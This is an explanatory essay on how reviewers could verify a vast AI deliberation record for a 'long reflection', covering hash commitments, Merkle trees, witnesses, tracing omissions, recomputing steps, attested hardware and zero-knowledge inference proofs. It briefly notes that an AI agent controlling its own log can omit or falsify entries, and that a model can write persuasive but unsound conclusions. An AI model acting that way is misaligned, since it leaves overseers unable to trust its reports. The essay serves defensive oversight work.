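# Verifying a vast AI deliberation record through sampling, summaries and independent reruns

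## What has to be verified and why no one can read it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, works out what is of value before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea, and both gave humans the central role. Other writers have since suggested that AI systems could do most of the thinking, in years or even weeks. The systems' written record would be far too long for anyone to read, so the people deciding whether to act on its conclusion would have to judge the record some other way.

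### From ten thousand years to a few weeks

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the long reflection the middle phase of a strategy for humanity. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes his plan, which is to reach a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, then achieve humanity's potential. MacAskill had described the idea two years earlier, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he thought a trivial delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years. Estimates of the length vary widely. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, in a passage that MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes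 about the long reflection*. MacAskill went as high as a million years in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). These figures are better read as delays worth accepting than as forecasts.

It is unclear whether the world could wait that long. The wiki entry *Long reflection* describes an objection to putting safety first and philosophy afterwards, which is that reducing existential risk trades off against keeping moral options open, so it may not be possible to separate the two stages. MacAskill now treats the long reflection more loosely, and in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) he presents it as one of several proposals for a society that is on track for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is.

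The suggestion of weeks comes from Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), which reports it from discussions that were not public at the time. Aldred argued that clock time is a poor measure of reflection if many very fast AI systems do most of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the reasoning behind such expectations. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year and that the efficiency of running them improves about tenfold. Together, these would let AI research effort grow 25 times a year at the point where it matches human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Moral philosophy, which needs no laboratory,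 is plausibly another such field. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog concludes as much in *For A Deep Reflection*, arguing that a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than a thousand years of human reflection would.

In a discussion under Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord wrote that he had imagined the reflection happening before superintelligence, with help from narrower and safer tools, and ideally lasting thousands of years. He was also wary of giving it a formal structure. The compressed version is therefore a different proposal under the old name. For verification, who takes part in the argument matters more than how fast it goes. If 10 billion people argue about a question over many generations, the people who act on the answer will have taken part in the argument, or at least grown up with it. After a few weeks of AI deliberation, they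 would have a conclusion and a very large record of an argument they took no part in.

### Why people who did not do the thinking would check it

Small differences in moral theory can lead to opposite recommendations. Totalism holds that the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. On critical-level views, adding a life makes a population better only if that life's welfare exceeds some threshold, and adding a life below the threshold makes it worse. The two views often recommend similar things when resources are modest. But with a galaxy's resources, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, totalism might favour creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds, which is close to the worst possible outcome on a critical-level view. An error in the deliberation could therefore lose nearly all the value at stake.

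People also can't rely on finding the conclusion convincing. Dai thinks humans are easily swayed by plausible-sounding philosophy, such as Objectivism and dialectical materialism, and that this flaw will take a long time to fix. A capable model could presumably write a persuasive final chapter even if the reasoning behind it were unsound.

A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* worried that every step of reasoning may be wrong, so the more steps people take before testing the result against the world, the more likely a catastrophic mistake becomes. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps in a row, and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Real arguments are not single chains, though, and several routes to the same conclusion can make up for a weak step. The commenter proposed trying things out in the world,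 which works for reversible decisions, but the long reflection is meant for irreversible ones.

Examining the AI systems is not enough to verify a deliberation they took part in. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that before people hand over major decisions, they should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, do philosophy well (professional philosophers could be asked to judge), have preferences that are stable but open to argument, and have already made good decisions where less was at stake. Such tests would be very useful, but they concern a system in general. A particular deliberation can be untrustworthy even if the model is trustworthy, because somebody chose the prompts, decided which drafts to keep and had custody of the files afterwards.

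The same essay predicts that people who hear unwelcome moral conclusions from AI systems may not believe them, and counts this as a reason to let the systems decide. It could equally be a reason to give people better means of checking. MacAskill's position in 2018 was closer to this second view. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI systems should supply arguments while people kept the judgement, at least at first, and that it would be "reckless" to tell the systems to find out what is right and then do it. People need to be able to examine the arguments for their judgement to mean much.

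### The four properties of integrity

The record of an AI deliberation is all the prompts, messages, stated reasoning and conclusions written down during it. A step is a unit of the record that a person can check by itself. A flaw is a step that is false, unsupported, unfairly argued or altered. A record has integrity if it is authentic, complete, fairly conducted and soundly reasoned. Any one of these properties can fail while the other three hold.

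Suppose several AI models have deliberated on whether settlers of other star systems should create as many minds as possible, even if each life is barely worth living. At the end of the record, the models reject that policy and adopt a critical-level view.

The record is authentic if the models named in it produced the text from the prompts shown, and nobody has changed the text since. An operator might announce a well-tested model and then, to save money, run an untested one under its name. The resulting record could be complete, represent each side and contain sound arguments, but it would not be authentic. The tests that gave people confidence in the announced model would not apply to the one that produced the text.

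A record is complete if nothing has been left out. For example, halfway through a debate, one model might object that any threshold for a life worth adding is arbitrary, and the others might answer the objection well. If a clerk deletes the exchange as a digression before publication, every remaining step is still genuine, the debate was still fair, and the conclusion still follows. But readers who would have found the answer weak won't know that the objection was raised.

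A deliberation is fairly conducted if its set-up does not favour one outcome. That means each serious position gets a competent advocate, comparable resources and a hearing that does not depend on speaking first. The organisers could openly violate this by assigning 900 copies of a model to develop the critical-level view and nine to develop totalism, and disclosing this on the record's opening page. The deliberation would be unfair even if none of the individual arguments were bad. The order in which material is considered can also favour one outcome. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post asks in what sequence a reflecting mind should read world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy, since what it learns early frames what it learns later. There may be no neutral sequence, in which case fairness is a matter of degree.

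The last thing to verify is the reasoning. The record is soundly reasoned if the evidence or earlier steps cited for each step do support it, and the conclusion follows from the steps. (Logicians reserve "sound" for arguments whose premises are all true. The word has a weaker sense here, since nobody can certify a basic moral premise.) An honest, full and balanced record can still fail this test because of a mistake. For example, an early step might define the threshold as welfare over a whole life, and a much later step might apply it to welfare at a single moment. The conclusion might depend on that switch, and the models might not detect it.

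### Integrity and truth

A record could have all four properties and still end in a false conclusion. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill offers Aristotle as a warning, because he was morally committed, extremely clever and ahead of his time on many issues, but still defended slavery. A transcript of Aristotle's thinking about slavery might have been genuine, complete and even careful by its own standards, while resting on a premise that almost everyone now finds abominable. Conversely, a forger can attach a fabricated debate to a true conclusion.

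In many fields an outside test would expose the difference. One of the commenters on Dai's post gives the example of a 2,048-bit number. Someone might search for its prime factors for a hundred years and miss most of them, but a single division can check any factor that another person proposes. Ethics has no such test. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that moral mistakes produce no empirical feedback, and that the only way to discover one is more moral reflection. He did suggest a rough substitute, which is to score moral theories by the bold claims their proponents made. Bentham and Mill score well because they argued for women's right to vote when common sense was against it, and Kant scores badly. But this judges old theories by present-day opinion, which a long reflection ought to question too. Some people hope that convergence among separate AI systems could serve as a sign of truth,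 but that depends on how separate the systems are.

Another commenter doubts that the factoring example carries over. A number has the same factors whatever method is used to find them. But on a broadly Humean view of ethics, in which values come from what people would endorse and not from independent moral facts, the right answer may just be the result of a reflection that people endorse. Checking still seems to matter on this view, because a rigged prompt or a deleted objection would change what the right answer is, or leave people with the output of a process they never endorsed. For a moral realist, who thinks there are independent facts to find, the integrity of the process is evidence about those facts, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the models are at philosophy. Realists and Humeans therefore both have reason to check the record, though they would draw different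 conclusions if it passed.

### A record of a billion steps

A record of 1 billion steps, at about 300 words each, would contain 300 billion words. Producing it would not require unusual hardware. If one copy of a model writes 50 words a second, 2,500 copies running day and night would finish in four weeks.

A person who reads 240 words a minute would need about 20.8 million hours to read the whole record. At 2,000 working hours a year, the reading alone would take about 10,400 person-years. If a hundred reviewers each work six hours a day for the 20 working days before a decision is due, they have 12,000 hours in total. At ten minutes a check, they can examine 72,000 steps, which is 0.0072 per cent of the record, or about one step in 14,000. Reading a step takes 75 seconds, which leaves the reviewer only about nine minutes to look up whatever the step relies on and decide whether it is sound.

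Hiring more reviewers does not solve the problem. Reading every step once within the same 20 days would take about 174,000 reviewers, and checking every step for ten minutes would take nearly 1.4 million. The example is also small compared with the original idea, in which 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would put in 100 trillion person-years. If records grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse project for AI research effort, the same hundred reviewers would check about 0.0003 per cent of the steps a year later.

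Since nobody can read the whole record, reviewers have to combine partial checks, and the order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the contents of the record without revealing them. This protects the record's authenticity and, from that moment on, its completeness. Reviewers then test authenticity further by checking whether the named models produced the text. Next, they read a random sample of steps for unsound reasoning and unfair conduct, then trace the conclusion back to its load-bearing steps, those whose failure would change it, and test the reasoning there. Because most people will see only summaries, reviewers compare these with the original passages to find distorted reasoning and missing objections. AI readers, which are models that search, classify or summarise the record for human reviewers,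 can cover all billion steps and look for lapses in reasoning or fairness too rare to find by sampling. Opponents of the conclusion then challenge both its reasoning and its fairness. After that come reruns, new deliberations on the same question by systems that do not see the first record. Reruns can expose a slanted set-up or faulty reasoning, and their results are also evidence, with many caveats, about whether the conclusion is true. Reviewers also have to look outside the record for material that never entered it, such as a discarded draft or a question the organisers kept off the agenda, because such omissions raise doubts about completeness and fairness.

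## Fixing the record so that later changes show

The operator holds the files until reviewers open the record, which may be some time after the deliberation ends. A commitment makes any rewriting during that period detectable. To produce one, the operator uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed size, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters.

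### Hashes and hash chains

The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop after "dog" it begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to a long text. The operator can therefore publish a hash now and the text later, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that they match.

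If a step is as short as "I vote to reject the policy", an outsider can hash that sentence and a few alternatives and see which one matches the step's hash. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each step before hashing it, and releasing the number with the text.

A single hash of the whole record would expose a later change. But to check even one step, a reviewer would have to download and hash all 300 billion words (roughly 1.8 terabytes), and a mismatch would not show which step had changed.

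Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) describes ways to certify when a document existed without having to trust the certifying service. In one scheme, each certificate includes a hash that depends on the certificates before it, so the service can't insert a backdated certificate without changing later ones, which other customers already hold. The operator of a deliberation could build a similar hash chain by hashing step 1, then hashing step 2 together with that result, and so on. Altering a word in step 2 would then change the hash for that step and every later one.

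Chains are slow to check, though. As *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* explains, showing that an element sits at the start of a chain means computing every hash from there to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million. Their tree-based design needed 3 KB. In a chain of 1 billion steps with 32-byte hashes, proving that one randomly chosen step was included would take about 16 GB of data on average.

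### A Merkle tree over eight steps

Crosby and Wallach started from the Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a record has eight steps. The operator hashes each step, which gives h1 to h8. The operator then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 give h12. Repeating this twice more leaves a single hash, the root, which the operator publishes as the commitment.

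```
                      root
              /                  \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1    h2  h3    h4     h5    h6  h7    h8
```

Suppose step 6 reads "The objection that any threshold is arbitrary remains unanswered", and after publication a clerk changes "unanswered" to "answered". This changes h6, and therefore h56, h5678 and the root. The other 11 hashes stay the same, but the recomputed root no longer matches the published one.

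A reviewer who wants to check step 6 doesn't need the other seven steps. The operator supplies the text of step 6 and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The reviewer hashes the text, joins the result with h5 to get h56, joins that with h78 to get h5678, and joins h1234 with that to get the root. If this root matches the published one, step 6 was in the record when the operator made the commitment, with exactly this wording. The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof.

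Each doubling of the record adds one hash to the proof. Since 2 to the power of 30 is slightly more than 1 billion, a proof for one step in the full record needs at most 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes, which is less than the text of the step. The proofs for all 72,000 steps that the hundred reviewers can read would total about 69 MB.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates used to verify a website's identity. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in their name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling from 2021, defines the tree for any number of entries. If the number is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below it, which for 1 billion steps is 536,870,912. The specification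 also requires adding one marker byte before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair. Without the markers, a dishonest operator could present the joined hashes h5 and h6 as the text of a step, and the proof would work.

Making the tree would take little computing power. In the running example, 2,500 copies of a model together produce about 417 steps a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

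### Showing that the log has only grown

An operator who publishes only one root, at the end, has four weeks to revise early steps in light of later ones. Publishing a root at regular intervals during the deliberation is better. Hourly publication would give 672 roots, each covering about 1.5 million more steps than the one before. Reviewers then need to know that each new root extends the old record and does not replace it.

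Suppose the operator publishes one root after six steps and another after eight. The six-step root is the hash of h1234 joined with h56. To show that the first six steps have not changed, the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reviewer hashes h1234 and h56 together and checks the result against the old root. Then the reviewer hashes h56 and h78 together to get h5678, hashes h1234 and h5678 together, and checks the result against the new root. If someone had altered step 2 between the two publications, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 could reproduce both roots.

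Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof and show that, for a log of n entries, it needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 1 billion steps, the limit is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. The 671 proofs linking all the hourly roots would total less than 1 MB, so anyone with a laptop could check them.

Somebody has to check the commitments. Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, and that a dishonest log-keeper who knows which commitments will go unaudited can tamper with those. Their design relies on at least one incorruptible auditor. For an important deliberation, many people would probably volunteer to audit.

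### Unfinished standards for AI agents

No agreed standard yet applies these methods to AI agents, but several proposals appeared in 2026 as Internet-Drafts. These are documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF describes drafts as "work in progress". They lapse after six months at most and can be replaced or abandoned at any time.

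*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) comes closest to what a deliberation would need. It proposes recording messages, requests to outside software and their results, the model's written reasoning, and system events such as the start of a session. A digital signature would cover the whole record, showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved exactly those bytes, but not which model wrote them. But some companies encrypt their models' reasoning, so reviewers might receive a correctly signed record with parts they could not read.

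Other drafts fit less well. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a hash chain with optional signatures, but to protect privacy the log would contain only hashes of a model's inputs and outputs, so the operator of a deliberation would have to store the text elsewhere. Under *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an independent custodian would hold a signed record of each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a decision that affects someone's rights. A deliberation's final recommendation might qualify, but hardly any of the billion steps before it would. That draft expires on 15 October 2026.

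Chains also cause problems when many copies of a model work at once. In Emirdag's scheme, nobody can add a record to a chain until the previous record is complete, so each agent gets its own chain, and nothing fixes the order of records in different chains. The running example would have 2,500 chains of about 400,000 steps each, and they would not show which copy spoke first. That might matter if early speakers framed the debate. The operator could also withhold a whole chain without leaving a gap in the others. Sharif deals with part of this by requiring any session that branches into parallel sessions to name them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, similarly propose a record for each delegation of work. A single Merkle tree over all the chains, with hourly roots, would go further by fixing the number of chains and roughly when each step was written.

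Another draft submitted to the IETF does use Merkle trees. It describes a log for each agent, with signed roots that independent witnesses cosign, and reports that one registry already runs the system.

The root is useless without the text, since nobody can reconstruct a billion steps from 32 bytes. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems, but that would be far too short for a decision about settling other star systems. The text takes up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, so libraries in several countries could keep full copies.

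### What witnesses and early publication can cure

A witness is an outside party that receives each root, checks the consistency proof linking it to the previous one, and signs the root. Witnesses are most useful against an operator who shows different records to different people. The operator might give critics of the critical-level view a record that contains their objection, and give the public a record without it. Each record would have its own root, and every inclusion and consistency proof would succeed. Laurie and colleagues admit that a log can do this in their system, and they leave the remedy to other work.

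The remedy is to compare roots, and Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass signed roots to one another or that the log-keeper publish each one where everybody will see it. Two different signed roots for the same number of steps would prove that the operator had signed two versions of the record. Keeping two versions would be harder still if a witness refused to sign the second, or if the root were printed in a few newspapers.

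Missing entries at the end of a hash chain are harder to deal with. If an operator cuts the last 10,000 steps, the remaining chain is still valid, because nothing in it depends on what came later. Sharif proposes a closing record containing the number of entries in the session and a hash of the whole session, with a copy of that hash in a separate append-only system. A session without a closing record counts as "orphaned", but monitoring software can add a substitute record after a crash. An operator who disliked the way a debate was going could therefore stop the machines and report a crash.

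With hourly roots, an operator could cut at most about 1.5 million steps from the end of the record without contradicting a published root. That is only 0.15 per cent of the record, but the models may write their conclusion in the last hour. The operator should announce the finishing time in advance and publish roots more often towards the end, perhaps every minute. Witnesses should treat a crash in the final hours as a reason to rerun that part.

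Witnesses who sign roots cannot protect against omissions by a system that writes its own log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. If a model drops an awkward reply before anyone hashes it, the witnesses will sign the root of the shortened log. The solution is a separate recorder, such as a gateway that carries every message between the models and hashes it before delivery. Sharif recommends independent recording for the more trusted deployments, and argues that the recorder has no incentive to leave things out. That seems too optimistic if the same company runs the recorder and the models. Emirdag treats the guarantees as void when one organisation is both operator and custodian. Even two separate organisations could collude, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. A deliberation could reduce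 this risk by having several custodians with opposing interests, one chosen by totalists and another by their critics.

Some entries are false from the start. The operator might insert a debate that never took place, or attribute a weak argument to the side it wants to lose. Hashing then preserves the false entry, and Birkholz and colleagues say that a signature does not guarantee that a record is truthful and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. They allow signing only at the end of a conversation or at set checkpoints, so there is always some time to make changes before the record is signed.

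Publishing roots early leaves less time to forge the record, but this helps less with AI systems than it would with people. A person would struggle to forge an hour of intricate debate within an hour, but an operator with twice the hardware could run a second, rigged deliberation at full speed and publish its roots on schedule. To detect that, reviewers would need evidence of which models and prompts produced the text, or an outside recorder that captured the messages as the models sent them.

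Published roots also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. A thief could sign a forged record and backdate it, but could not add its root to a newspaper that had already been printed.

Some deletions are legitimate, because data protection law may require an operator to erase personal details. Sharif's draft allows for this with a "tombstone", an entry that keeps the erased record's hash and states why the content was removed. Verifiers then accept the break in the chain. An operator could misuse a tombstone to remove an embarrassing argument, though the tombstone would remain visible. A debate about population ethics should contain very little personal data, so reviewers would be right to ask about every tombstone they found.

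### Why hashing can't show completeness

A hash covers only the text it was computed from. Suppose the clerk from the earlier example deletes the exchange about arbitrary thresholds before the operator publishes a root covering it. The remaining steps will form a valid tree, and every later check will succeed. The deletion will show if the operator has already published that root.

Numbering the entries doesn't solve this. Emirdag has verifiers reject any chain with a gap in its numbers, and argues that a gap would reveal missing entries even if an attacker controlled the recording software. But if that software assigns the numbers, the attacker can drop an entry before it gets one, and the next entry will get the number it would have had, leaving no gap.

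Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. Agno's *AgentSystems Notary*, a logging tool for AI agents, saves the input and final response of each run but not the exchanges in between. If the tool fails to store a hash, the run normally continues. Agno warns that a matching hash shows only that the captured text is unchanged, not that the record is complete.

A financial auditor who picks sales from a company's ledger and looks for the paperwork behind them can discover invented sales, but not sales the company left out. To find those, auditors use a method called tracing, in which they start from an independent source, such as a haulier's delivery notes, and look for each delivery in the ledger.

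Certificate Transparency has a similar check. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who later sees that timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log. In a deliberation, an outside philosopher who submits an objection could similarly get a signed receipt. After publication, the philosopher could ask the operator for proof that the objection is in the record, and make the receipt public if the operator can't provide it.

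For the models' own messages, the independent source could be the company that rents out the computers. If it logs the time and a hash of every response, reviewers can draw 300 entries at random from its log and look for each one in the record. If 1 per cent of the responses were missing, reviewers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 300. This test is nearly useless against a small, targeted deletion. If the clerk removed one exchange of 20 steps from a billion, 300 random draws would have about six chances in a million of hitting it. Receipts held by people who care about particular arguments are much better for detecting such deletions, because each holder checks the entry they most want to find.

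Comparing the record's total word count with the computer company's bill can also reveal omissions. If the record contains 300 billion words and the bill covers 330 billion, the operator has to explain the other 30 billion, though failed requests and test runs might account for some of them. The bill could also expose a more ambitious deception, in which an operator runs ten deliberations, commits to each in private, and reveals only the one whose conclusion it likes. All the proofs for that one would succeed, but the bill would be about ten times what one deliberation should cost.

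Tracing cannot find an argument that nobody made, and its reliability depends on how independent the source is of the operator. If the operator owns the data centre, the usage logs are also the operator's own records. Reviewers would then have to rely on outside evidence such as the electricity supplier's meter readings, which can suggest how much computing took place but not what anyone wrote.

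## Checking that the named models produced the record

Matching roots show that nobody has changed the text since the operator published them. The text could still have come from a cheaper model, an undisclosed prompt, or an editor who rewrote replies before the recorder hashed them. Output can also differ from the named model's by accident. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. By a coarse measure of how the model called outside software, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version.

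### What the operator must commit to in advance

To check where a step came from, reviewers need everything that determined its wording. Before the deliberation starts, the operator should publish a commitment to the models' weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training), the system prompts (each model's standing instructions), the source documents, the software version and the numerical precision. The prompts must be the exact text that reaches the model. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that one model's template inserts the current date into its system prompt. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the date alone made the outputs differ on up to 37.6 per cent of problems.

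The operator also has to fix the sampling settings and the random seeds. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It scores every possible next token, and a sampling program then picks one, usually with some randomness. The temperature setting controls how much randomness, and the seed is the number that starts the random number generator. An operator who could choose the seeds might run the final debate a thousand times and keep a run in which the critical-level view won, and every step of that run would be genuine. To rule this out, the operator could calculate each seed from the step's number and a public lottery draw held after the commitment.

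### Why identical inputs can give different text

One check is to run the named model again on the same input and compare the results, but the same model can give different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, split long sums into parts, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Even on one machine, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing.

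These tiny differences can change the text when two tokens have nearly the same score, and one changed token may change everything after it. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three types of Nvidia GPU with sampling randomness turned off. Depending on the model and test, 31 to 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to a much larger model gave 80 different replies.

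Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the order of the additions. When Cooper and colleagues did so for the bulk of the arithmetic, the differences between GPUs disappeared in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, a single problem still differed because one part of the model used code that behaves differently on different chips. Thinking Machines Lab got identical results in 1,000 runs on fixed hardware, with a throughput penalty that *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts at about 61.5 per cent for the first version. Later methods have a smaller penalty. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one that generates text at normal speed, checks it against a fixed calculation and redoes any part that differs. Even with fixed arithmetic, the server's scheduler and cache must supply the same input each time, as *Vosti* (2026) points out.

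An operator could choose such a system when planning a deliberation. Reviewers with the same software and a suitable GPU could then check for an exact match, and any mismatch would need an explanation.

### Recomputing randomly chosen steps

If the operator used ordinary software, reviewers have to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* uses the random seed to do this. In a common form of sampling, the program adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A reviewer who has the weights and the seed can feed the prompt and the recorded reply through the model in one pass, add the same noise, and check whether each recorded token has the highest total. Over 98 per cent do. For the rest, the reviewer measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest. Rounding tends to produce small gaps between tokens with similar totals, while a different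 model or seed produces larger ones. The reviewer then compares the average gap with the averages from runs known to be genuine.

A step of 300 words is about 400 tokens. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or up to about a dozen steps. A model from a different family would presumably be easier to detect than any of these changes.

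Edited words are harder to find. If the clerk stops a reply halfway, changes "unanswered" to "answered", and lets the model continue, everything after the edit is genuine output. Only one token in 400 is out of place, so the average gap may look normal. Reviewers should therefore check the largest gap in each step as well as the average.

Suppose the operator substituted 1 per cent of the steps, and reviewers recompute 300 steps drawn at random after the final root is public. As with the missing responses in the computer company's log, the reviewers have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one substitution, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If they recognise only half the substitutions they draw, their chance of finding one falls to 78 per cent, and they would need to recompute about 600 steps to bring it back to 95 per cent. If the operator substituted only one step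 in 10,000, which is still 100,000 steps, 300 draws would have about a 3 per cent chance of including one.

False alarms complicate this check. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their detectors at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest samples. At that threshold, 300 genuine steps would produce three flags on average. The reviewers would expect to draw the same number of substituted steps from the dishonest record. They therefore need either a much stricter threshold, which misses more substitutions, or exact arithmetic.

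If each of the 300 steps comes with 20,000 tokens of earlier text, the reviewers have to process about 6 million tokens, which might cost $20 at current prices. The main obstacle is access to the weights. Anyone can download an open model and check it against the commitment, but the owner of a closed model would have to let reviewers run the test on its premises or ask the public to trust its own staff.

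An older method, TOPLOC, needs no seeds. The server saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model writes, and a checker recomputes the fingerprint from the text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes its use in training a model on strangers' computers, with random checks, rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a cheat can write any text by hand, run the right model over it and save a fingerprint that matches. The clerk's edited reply would pass this check. TOPLOC is useful against an operator who wants to save money on computing, but the operator of a deliberation may care more about what it concludes than about saving money.

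### Hardware that attests what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Reviewers compare the signed hash with the one the operator committed to. For a deliberation, the sealed software should also check the weights and sign a hash of every prompt and reply. Otherwise reviewers would know which program was running but not which text it produced.

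This method covers every step with by far the least extra computing time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 chips lost about 1 to 3 per cent of throughput on a well-configured system, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. At 3 per cent, the four-week deliberation would take about 20 hours longer. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be welcome.

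To rely on attestation, reviewers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that its keys have stayed secret. *ZKPROV* (2025) notes that such hardware remains open to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from traces such as timing or power use. An operator that has the machines in its own building for a month is well placed to try such an attack, and could use a stolen key to attest to anything. Attestation also has to be in place from the first step, whereas reviewers can recompute a step years later if somebody has kept the weights. Anthropic has published a design for its own models, which it calls a sketch of early research.

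### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With the third method, reviewers need neither the weights nor special hardware. The operator commits to the weights, then computes a mathematical proof for each reply that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. Forging a proof would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

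Until recently this was far too slow. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that one such system would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which was tested on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. A proof takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same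 model.

FlashProve has limits that would matter for a deliberation. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and does not cover random sampling. To avoid the rounding problem, it proves the output of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and this version can choose different words from the ordinary model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. The operator would have to run the whole-number model from the start, because FlashProve could not prove a record made with the ordinary one.

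*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) addresses some of these limits. It proves entire replies with up to 16,384 tokens of text, including sampling from a seed that the operator did not choose. The models are smaller, at about 30 billion parameters. For two of them, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models. Reviewers could recompute those models' replies anyway, but checking a proof doesn't require GPUs or a tolerance for rounding.

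Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The running example contains about 400 billion tokens, so proving all of it would take about 98 million proofs and cost roughly $6 million, or more if each step depends on a lot of earlier text. The proofs would fill nearly 14 petabytes, and checking them would take 1,000 processor cores three weeks. That is affordable for a decision about settling other star systems. Proving only the 300 random steps would cost about $20.

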